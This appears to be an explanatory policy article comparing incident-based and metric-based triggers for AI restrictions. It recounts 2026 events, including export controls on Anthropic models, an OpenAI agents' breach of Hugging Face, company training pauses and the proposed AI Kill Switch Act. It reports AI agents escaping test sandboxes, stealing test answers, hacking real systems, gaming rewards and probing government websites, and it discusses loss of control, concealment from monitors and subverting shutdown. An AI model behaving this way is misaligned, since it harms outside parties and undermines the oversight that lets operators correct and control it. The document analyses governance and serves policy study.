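# Observed incidents versus continuous metrics as triggers for AI restrictions

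## What a trigger for AI restrictions is

A trigger for AI restrictions is a condition, set in advance by a law, an agreement or a company policy, that starts an obligation, a government power or a restriction on AI systems when it is met. There are two main kinds. An incident trigger is met when a discrete event happens in the world, such as an attack, an accident or a loss of control over an AI system. A metric trigger is met when a repeatedly measured quantity, such as a model's score on a test of hacking ability, crosses a set value or rate of change.

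People who expect trouble from AI soon and people who expect none for decades can both accept a conditional rule of this sort, because it restricts nobody until its condition is met. Choosing the condition is awkward because waiting for an incident means that somebody may have to get hurt first, while acting on a measurement means holding back a valuable technology based on a number that many people will not trust. The choice became practical in the summer of 2026, when restrictions on AI systems took effect.

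### The parts of a trigger

Disaster relief already uses triggers. For a given hazard, the Red Cross draws up an Early Action Protocol, a formal document that sets the trigger, where help will go and who does what. PreventionWeb's *Well-designed triggers support decision-making for anticipatory action* explains that money set aside beforehand is released once conditions reach the trigger.

The drafter of an AI trigger has to specify what to observe, who observes it, who decides whether the condition is met, what restriction follows, and what ends that restriction. Observing and deciding are separate jobs, though one body can do both. For example, a company can test its own model while a regulator decides what the result means. The release condition is what somebody must show before the restriction lifts. A pause without one tends to last as long as whoever imposed it is willing to keep it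 in place.

### Coordinated pausing and if-then commitments

*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, developed the idea of tying a pause to a test result in detail in September 2023. It considered what the developers of the most capable ("frontier") models should do if a test revealed a dangerous ability. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93 percent had already agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but there was no procedure for doing so.

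In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, developers or auditors test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model shows them, it "fails", and its developer stops training it, holds back its release, restricts access to similar models already on the market and stops publishing related research. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models too. An investigation follows, and work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett offered four versions, which differ mainly in who holds each role.

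| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides that work may resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, third parties or both | Nobody; there is only public pressure and whistleblowing | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
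| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

They thought the mutual auditor came close to the best balance of desirability and feasibility. They did not say where the line should be, and called that one of the hardest parts. A pause is so intrusive that a false alarm would be harmful, but missing a real danger could be far worse. For the release condition, they suggested a safety threshold higher than the danger threshold, so that a model would have to pass harder and more varied tests to leave a pause than the ones that triggered it.

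In September 2024, Holden Karnofsky wrote a primer on "if-then commitments" for the Carnegie Endowment, crediting the term to an earlier paper. He had worked on the underlying idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated condition comes true. For AI, if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. Karnofsky called X a "tripwire capability". In their policies, companies usually refer to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stated safeguards or limits must apply.

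His main example is a model that could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The model crosses the tripwire when it would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10 percent. The developer may then release the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that can do neither should not keep the model. Because practical tests are easier than the real task, the commitment can include a buffer that requires the safeguards once tests suggest the model is near the tripwire.

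In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), he added criteria for choosing tripwires. One is that the threat should carry a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. This excludes many harms. In his Carnegie Endowment paper, he concedes that if-then commitments suit discrete catastrophes better than risks that build up over many smaller incidents. Harms of the second kind are standing conditions, small in each case but spread over many people, with no clear start or end.

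In 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built its Responsible Scaling Policy on if-then commitments. Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy paired capability levels with required safeguards and included a commitment to pause. In February 2026, the company replaced that structure with published risk reports, nonbinding goals and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, keeps the new structure. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) reported that pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high.

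Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that would come early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to persuade governments. He also described enormous pressure to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, because the opposite finding would have obliged it to pause alone. He does not think the company made an unreasonable call. Critics commenting on the LessWrong copy argued that a company that can rewrite the condition whenever it likes has not committed to anything. Karnofsky replied that he had always allowed for escape clauses in his writing and had put his hopes in regulation.

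Both complaints arise because the same company observed the capability, decided whether the condition was met, bore the consequences of that decision, and controlled the text. A better test would have made the capability easier to observe, but the company would still have had the other three roles.

### Reporting duties, powers and automatic restrictions

Crossing a "threshold" in an AI rule often only triggers a duty to report, though people tend to assume it stops something. In the same *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* debate, one participant pointed out that "compute thresholding" can mean either a limit on how much computing power a training run may use or a duty to report runs above a certain size. The participant had seen political support for the reporting duty and almost none for the limit.

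A duty to report obliges someone to inform an authority while the AI system stays in service. It doesn't determine what the authority does next. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list the options as sharing the information, disclosing it, auditing the company or taking regulatory action. They studied nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, partly because the prospect of a fine deters people from reporting voluntarily. People will likewise file fewer voluntary reports if a report can trigger a ban.

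A power allows an official to act but doesn't require it. Alaga and Schuett give the example of the US Federal Trade Commission, which might use its existing consumer-protection powers to enforce a pause.

An automatic restriction takes effect once the condition holds. Suppose an AI agent disables a hospital's network. A reporting duty requires the developer to file a form. A discretionary power lets a minister suspend the agent, and the developer will lobby the minister not to. An automatic restriction suspends the agent, and the developer has to argue for lifting the suspension, which is a much weaker position. Someone still has to judge whether the condition holds, however, and the developer will lobby them instead.

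### Incidents, metrics and the blurred line between them

Researchers and statutes define "incident" differently. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD, Perset and Aranda (2024) define an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. They call an event that could plausibly have led to such harm a "hazard". *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) also ties the word "incident" to a loss. Wei and Heim include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. An AI agent that escapes a test environment and damages nothing would therefore set off a trigger based on Wei and Heim's definition, but not one based on the OECD's.

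Definitions of "loss of control" vary even more. Broadly, a loss-of-control incident is one in which an AI system acts against its developer's or operator's intentions and beyond their effective control. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes, is much stricter and requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares an earlier edition of that report with the EU's code of practice, under which people need only lose the ability to "reliably direct" a system. Systems already on sale could plausibly meet the code's definition but could hardly meet the report's.

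In a July 2026 incident, AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, discovered that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Its staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovery. The incident fits the broad definition but not the 2026 report's, because staff quickly regained control.

The episode can also be expressed as a rate. AISI ran the test 122 times, and agents misbehaved in this way in 10 runs, or about 8 percent. Under a rule with a 5 percent limit, the same facts would be a metric trigger. Any count of incidents can be compared with a limit in this way, and Perset and Aranda allow for counts by letting a "series of events" make up one serious incident.

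A continuous metric can also produce an event, because a slow trend crosses a threshold on a particular date, and the crossing can be announced. Alaga and Schuett call a failed test an "incident" that a developer might enter in an incident database. Similarly, the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 was a set of readings. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists it among the events that changed technology policy, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later.

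Even where the two kinds of trigger blur together, they can differ in whether anyone can see the condition approaching. Officials can watch a test score rise and prepare before it reaches the threshold, but an attack may come without warning unless someone has been recording near misses. This affects lead time, the time between a trigger firing and the harm it should prevent. An incident trigger that requires harm gives no lead time for that first harm, only for the next one. IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, suggests that loss of control would come gradually and then suddenly, in which case a good metric could detect the gradual part.

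The metric has to be fast, however, or it will measure the danger from the previous generation of models. Anthropic backed an extensive laboratory trial of biological risk and found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are out by the time they finish.

### Warning shots, fire alarms, warning signs and near misses

People use several looser terms, including "warning shot", for events that change minds about a technology. AI Impacts, a research project, collected definitions and found that people use the terms inconsistently. In the strictest sense, a warning shot is a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of human extinction by making people worry about later catastrophes. Today the term usually means an event short of catastrophe that people take as evidence of a larger danger. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an essay from August 2026, applies it to events that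 could persuade people who are still waiting for evidence, often by causing harm well short of extinction.

A fire alarm makes it common knowledge that people should act and that acting is socially acceptable. It doesn't have to hurt anyone or even provide new information. Many people may already have suspected the danger privately, and the alarm lets them act without looking foolish. A warning sign is any event that increases concern, whatever its size. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 was a warning sign, but it doesn't meet the strict definition of a warning shot because the harm it caused was too small to measure.

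The AI Impacts collection does not include the term "near miss". Whether an event is a near miss depends on what could have happened, even if nobody noticed, so one that a company hushes up still counts. An event is a warning shot only if people hear about it.

The collection includes the term "trigger event", which comes from the theory of protest and means a shocking, widely publicised incident that makes the public recognise a social problem. It is easily confused with a regulatory trigger, which is a condition written down beforehand that takes effect when it is met, however the public reacts. Whether an event was a trigger event, a fire alarm or a warning shot depends on how people reacted, so no one can know until afterwards.

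### One danger, written twice

Either kind of trigger can use AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure as its condition. The two drafts below contain the same restriction, and their numbers are invented.

| Part | Incident trigger | Metric trigger |
|---|---|---|
| What to observe | An attack in which AI did a material share of the work cuts water, power or fuel to 100,000 people for 24 hours | A model completes a simulated attack on an industrial control system in at least 5 of 10 attempts |
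| Who observes | Utilities and AI providers | A public testing institute |
| Who decides | The national cybersecurity agency | The same institute, when it certifies the score |
| What follows | Developers must limit advanced hacking functions to vetted users | The same |
| What ends it | The agency finds that developers have closed off the misuse behind the attack | Outside testers can no longer get the attack out of the model |

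The incident draft is hard to apply to the real cases that *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* describes, even setting aside AI's role. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power companies cut off about 230,000 people, enough for the rule, but only for a few hours. In 2021 attackers hit the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier in the southeastern United States, but not the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down itself, so lawyers could argue for months over whether the attack "cut" the supply. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota. When the essay appeared the next month, investigators had not confirmed what part AI played, so the cybersecurity agency could not yet have declared the condition met.

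Under the metric draft, officials would have had a warning two months before Minnesota. According to a secondary account, Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, the British institute reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had become the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in roughly 3 of 10 attempts. That is below the draft's threshold of 5, so the restriction would not have begun, but officials would have known how close the model was. The same account reports that the model broke into a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. If the drafter had picked that test and kept the same threshold, the restriction would have begun in May.

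The metric draft can also fail to trigger restrictions if attackers use a model that the institute never tested, and it can trigger them unnecessarily. Karnofsky accepts that a model might do well on the hardest test anyone can practically run and still lack the dangerous capability outside the laboratory. He would act anyway, because there would be no practical way left to check.

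## What set off the AI restrictions of June to September 2026

None of the restrictions that began between June and September 2026 rested on a rule as explicit as either of those drafts. The US government imposed one, using export-control powers it had never applied to an AI model. Companies adopted the rest voluntarily. Only one of the companies' decisions followed from a condition published beforehand, a threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. Seventeen days after disclosing that its own agents had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI announced that a model might have reached that threshold.

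### The June export controls

According to Willison (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable, the version for general use, had safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos ran without them for selected partners. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off both models from every foreign national, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

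The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites press reports that a US company had alerted senior officials to a way to bypass the models' safeguards and access their hacking abilities. Anthropic, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, complained that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had seen a demonstration that it believed was the cause. The technique demonstrated had found a few minor, already known software flaws, and Anthropic found that other public models could identify them without a bypass. The company argued that applying this standard to every developer would essentially stop new frontier releases.

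Officials acted on the discovery of a weakness in a safeguard, which is at most a "hazard" in the OECD's terms. Nobody had reported an attack and no test score had crossed a set threshold, so the case doesn't fit either an incident trigger or a metric trigger well. Anthropic could not have known that it was close to being restricted, because the department had never said what sort of weakness would be serious enough. Mayer Brown suggested that the department could later publish a formal control, so that developers would know which thresholds concern the government.

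The legal basis was also new. The department relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. It had told industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

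On 26 June the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos again. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that officials had found capabilities in GPT-5.6 similar to those that led to the Anthropic order. This is closer to a metric trigger, since officials compared a new model with a level of ability that had already led to a restriction. But developers had no published test or number to check their models against.

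The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. These are all promises about future conduct, whereas a release condition written in advance would probably have required a demonstration that the bypass had stopped working. The department kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed.

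### The Hugging Face breach

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of an internal test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. According to Nolan, the agents were taking a cybersecurity test and stole its answers. Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the agents also got into four other services, which OpenAI has not named.

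This was a loss-of-control incident in the broad sense, because the agents acted against their developer's intentions and, for about a week, without its knowledge. It was also the first event of the summer that could plausibly have set off an incident trigger, but no such trigger was in force. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally" in a podcast that Semafor quotes.

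OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and barred researchers from using it. It also stopped all runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the stopped work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume. OpenAI cited no rule requiring these first steps when it described them. Some outside experts told Fortune that the breach might itself show that a model had reached "Critical", the highest risk level in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI did not confirm this.

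### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

Lawmakers then introduced a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) puts the number of signatories at 1,134. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

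The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing frontier development, should that become necessary. They neither asked anyone to slow down nor said what should trigger a restriction. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, publicly disagreed and objected to restricting superintelligence to a few institutions.

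The breach probably affected when people signed the statement and how many did, but the request itself owed at least as much to the trend of AI doing more of the work of building AI. Nolan later reported the statement as a result of the breach, and the timing fits. But the signatories' main concern was AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them, which the Hugging Face agents were not doing. Anthropic had raised that concern in June, when it published research showing that Claude was writing the large majority of the company's new code. David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs the nonprofit Evitable, guessed that many signatories felt "a general sense of uneasiness that a lot of things contribute to".

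### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that sets its risk levels, contained a metric trigger. The 2025 version requires OpenAI to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development if a model reaches a Critical capability threshold, whether or not it plans to release the model. Work has to stop only if those safeguards are missing, though news reports often describe the requirement as a promise to pause. An internal group of OpenAI's leaders recommends which safeguards to require, the company's leadership decides whether to accept the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI therefore tests the model, interprets the result and bears the cost, as Anthropic did under its original policy.

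A model reaches the cybersecurity threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a high-level goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days.

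OpenAI acted when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, a lower bar than finding that it had. It immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and monitored the model wherever it worked as an agent. It reached a firm conclusion 25 days later, on 1 September, when it designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first of its models at that level. By then Astra had a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws, and in expert-led trials it had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Had OpenAI waited for that evidence, it would have spent most of August developing a Critical model under weaker controls.

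Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggested the delay may be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

### What OpenAI paused, and for which reason

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding as reasons, and added that rapid progress in its internal research had made the work more urgent.

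Readers can partly separate the causes of the package by using the company's three August and September posts. Because the company announced everything together, readers could easily take the whole package as a response to one cause.

| Measure | When it began | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| Deactivating the research model involved in the breach | After the breach | The breach |
| Stopping research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the breach | The breach |
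| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release | After the breach, no exact dates | The breach and the Astra finding |
| Pausing Astra work that fell short of the new security controls | 7 August | The Astra finding |
| Monitoring every use of Astra with tools, beyond training and evaluation | After the 7 August finding | The Astra finding |
| Holding back the largest planned run | By 18 August | The breach and the Astra finding |

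The cause of the two-week pause is the least clear. In its September post, OpenAI described the pause as coming after the Hugging Face incident and did not mention the threshold as a cause. If the pause started on the day of the disclosure, it would have ended on 4 August, before the Astra finding. This suggests that the breach was the trigger. But according to Forlini, OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had an interest in saying this, since planning ahead looks better than reacting to its own accident, but the account could still be partly true.

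OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once it had met its new safety and security requirements. Nobody outside the company had to agree to the restart. OpenAI continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI used the breach to build a new measurement that a metric trigger could use from then on. It took the hardest tasks from the test the agents had been taking and added decoy targets, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went for the decoys in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the original setting, while Astra never did.

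OpenAI also wrote a small automatic rule for itself. When monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI puts the monitoring overhead at roughly 20 percent of the computing power used by the monitored activity.

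### Anthropic's partial pause

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, after an error in an outside evaluator's setup left the models connected to the internet. The AISI incident became public on 4 August. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which its models train. Most of the training had resumed by then, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring software.

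Incidents clearly set off this pause, which came with no capability finding comparable to the one on Astra. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) points out that Anthropic had until then argued that advancing capabilities gave no immediate reason to pause as long as the company followed its safety guardrails.

The same post describes an earlier stop that was prompted by continuous monitoring rather than by the breach or any outside event. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after noticing that it was learning to game its rewards. By spring its engineers were producing training environments faster than its reviewers could check them, and in April it froze all changes to them for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults, and put them back only after fixing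 them. Anthropic had not set a limit in advance, so the decision depended on managers noticing the strain and caring about it. The company now suspects that this work prevented worse incidents, and that the faults it missed contributed to the ones in July.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, adds two explanations for both companies' behaviour. Some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which both companies had endorsed within hours. Both were also reportedly preparing to go public, and seemed to be competing to appear more attentive to safety without losing customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, welcomed the pauses but called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

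### September: a call to slow down and a second pause

On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to slow development so that safety measures could catch up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that this came a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and the industry, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Altman supported a voluntary slowdown. Amodei's stated reason was a trend. He told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), that exponential growth was a warning sign. He also warned that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, which would be much worse than the incidents of July. He did not turn either the trend or the forecast into a condition that would start a restriction.

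OpenAI paused the training of its latest models again on 25 September, hours after disclosing a review of several summer incidents in which agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press). One group of agents found access keys for government data at the Department of Education but gathered only public information. Another took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that evaluates AI systems, also reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed that.

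According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's own incident report attributes the pause to a separate escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September, although the Associated Press report gives the impression that the government websites set it off. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. The pause covered training, evaluation and tool use inside the company, but not public products. OpenAI considered the escape less serious than its earlier incidents but still decided not to restart the training run in which it happened.

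In July OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had broken into another company. In September it caught a smaller escape within minutes and stopped a wide range of work in response. The summer's events had encouraged better monitoring and a lower tolerance for incidents, and both probably contributed to the September response. Any trigger that counts incidents has to allow for changes in monitoring, because a company that monitors better will report more incidents even if its models behave no worse.

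OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to pause again. This is a kind of release condition, but only OpenAI can tell when it has been met. The US government did not add to this condition. That week President Trump had agreed with President Xi of China to share information on AI dangers, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

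### The European inquiry

The European Commission acted later and has so far restricted nothing. On 2 August, after OpenAI had disclosed the breach, it gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

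If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. The incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October, when *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) covered the inquiry. An incident rule that covers only products on the market could miss incidents that happen during testing.

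### How far the causes can be separated

The Astra finding is not a clean test of whether a metric alone can trigger restrictions, because it came soon after several incidents. In the 17 days before it, OpenAI had disclosed the breach, more than a thousand AI workers had signed a public statement, and Anthropic and AISI had reported incidents of their own. OpenAI might have followed its policy anyway. The closest case without such pressure was in February, when Anthropic faced ambiguous test results and no public emergency, and replaced its commitment to pause with non-binding goals. That is one case at another company, and Anthropic had not found that a model had crossed a threshold. It still gives some reason to doubt that a company would follow a threshold in a voluntary policy without a recent incident.

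The breach is evidence against relying on the threshold alone. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as "High", one level below Critical, yet Sol helped break into Hugging Face, so the Critical threshold produced a missed alarm. Astra, which crossed the threshold, behaved much better than Sol in the decoy tests. A trigger based on capability would therefore have restricted Astra but not Sol. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, but the July incidents also depended on what models were inclined to do and how well their developers had contained them. The Astra restriction was still not a false alarm, because criminals could misuse a well-behaved model if they got past its safeguards.

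The incidents had wider effects than the threshold. The Astra finding changed how OpenAI handled Astra and other cyber-related work. The breach stopped work across OpenAI's research clusters and led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found incidents that it then had to act on. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the breach had started a broader change in how the laboratories think about scaling safely. But the threshold let OpenAI tighten its controls on Astra before the model had harmed anyone.

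Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that paused voluntarily. Their pauses show which events and measurements led a few executives to act in one unusual summer, according to what those executives chose to publish. A laboratory that saw a similar warning and kept training would not appear in the record. The June controls were the only compulsory measure, and the government imposed them under an unwritten standard, based on a demonstration it never published.

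## How laws and bills define a triggering incident

The officials who cut off Anthropic's models in June had no legal definition of an AI emergency. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote in an opinion piece that Washington had "no defined risk thresholds, no graduated options" and had to improvise with a trade instrument. On 23 July, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off an AI system in response to a "covered incident". California, New York and the European Union already define AI incidents in law, but under those laws an incident only triggers a duty for the company to report it.

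### The four kinds of covered incident

The bill applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, offer it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The department would update both definitions every year. Four kinds of event count as covered incidents if they happen outside testing.

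One triggering incident is sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down, even if no harm results. The clause does not specify who must interfere, so it could cover a hacker or an employee as well as the system itself. But someone must first have tried to shut the system down, which people do only once they have noticed a problem.

Unintended conduct by the system counts as a triggering incident if it kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. This is the only clause that requires harm, so it is the only one that can't be triggered before a first disaster. It could cover misuse as well as accidents, since a developer would not have intended a criminal to use its model to paralyse a port.

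Concealment counts when a system hides "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. Investigators can often establish a hidden action from logs, and a hidden capability by testing the model again. A hidden intention is much harder to establish because they would need a convincing account of what the model was trying to do.

The broadest clause covers a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives four examples:

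- disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another "high-stakes context"
- altering operational rules or safety restrictions without permission
- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model

The clause introduces these examples with the word "including", so it isn't limited to them, and it sets no minimum severity. Read literally, it would cover a coding agent that tampers with a customer's tests so that its faulty program passes. The International AI Safety Report's strict definition is much narrower. If Congress passed this wording, it would cover a great many incidents at companies, and officials would have to decide which ones mattered.

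### What the department could order

The company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it, which is slow for an emergency power. Officials would often have to rely on somebody else to alert them sooner, as Hugging Face did in July when it went to law enforcement.

To issue an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that a covered incident "has occurred", after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A credible risk of one is not enough. But three of the four clauses require no harm, so the Secretary could act before anyone got hurt.

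The order must be proportionate. It can require the company to stop running the system, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. The Secretary "may" issue it, so the power is discretionary, and the developer's lobbyists could press the Secretary not to use it. The listed measures do not include stopping the training of a model, which OpenAI and Anthropic did on their own initiative in the summer. The list is not exhaustive, so an order to stop training might be lawful, but a company could contest it.

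A company under an order must preserve the model's weights and its operating records, notify users as far as it can, and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance, inspecting the site if necessary, and reports to Congress. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is considered denied. The company can also appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Penalties are up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an order.

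The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no standard that a company could meet to have it lifted. A developer that had fixed the fault would still depend on the Secretary's discretion or a judge's ruling to have the order removed.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The tracking site PolicyRisk, in *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists 12 cosponsors by 19 October, two of them Republicans, and no votes. The bill's prospects may have improved when House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November, as he wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

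### Whether the July breach would have counted

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Lieu's office, the sponsors promise that the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face breach and the June export order. Two weeks later, in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu cited models' "unauthorized hacks of other companies" as the reason for urgency. It is doubtful whether the bill's text covers either case. The copy on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the drafters probably never checked their wording against the breach.

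The main obstacle is the exclusion for "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, from Tom's Hardware, concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power.

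The bill's wording offers good support for that conclusion. The agents were still working on the test when they entered Hugging Face's systems, because they were looking for the test's answers. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that, among other conditions, takes place in a controlled environment. A test that escapes its environment would therefore stop being red-teaming, but it could still be "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

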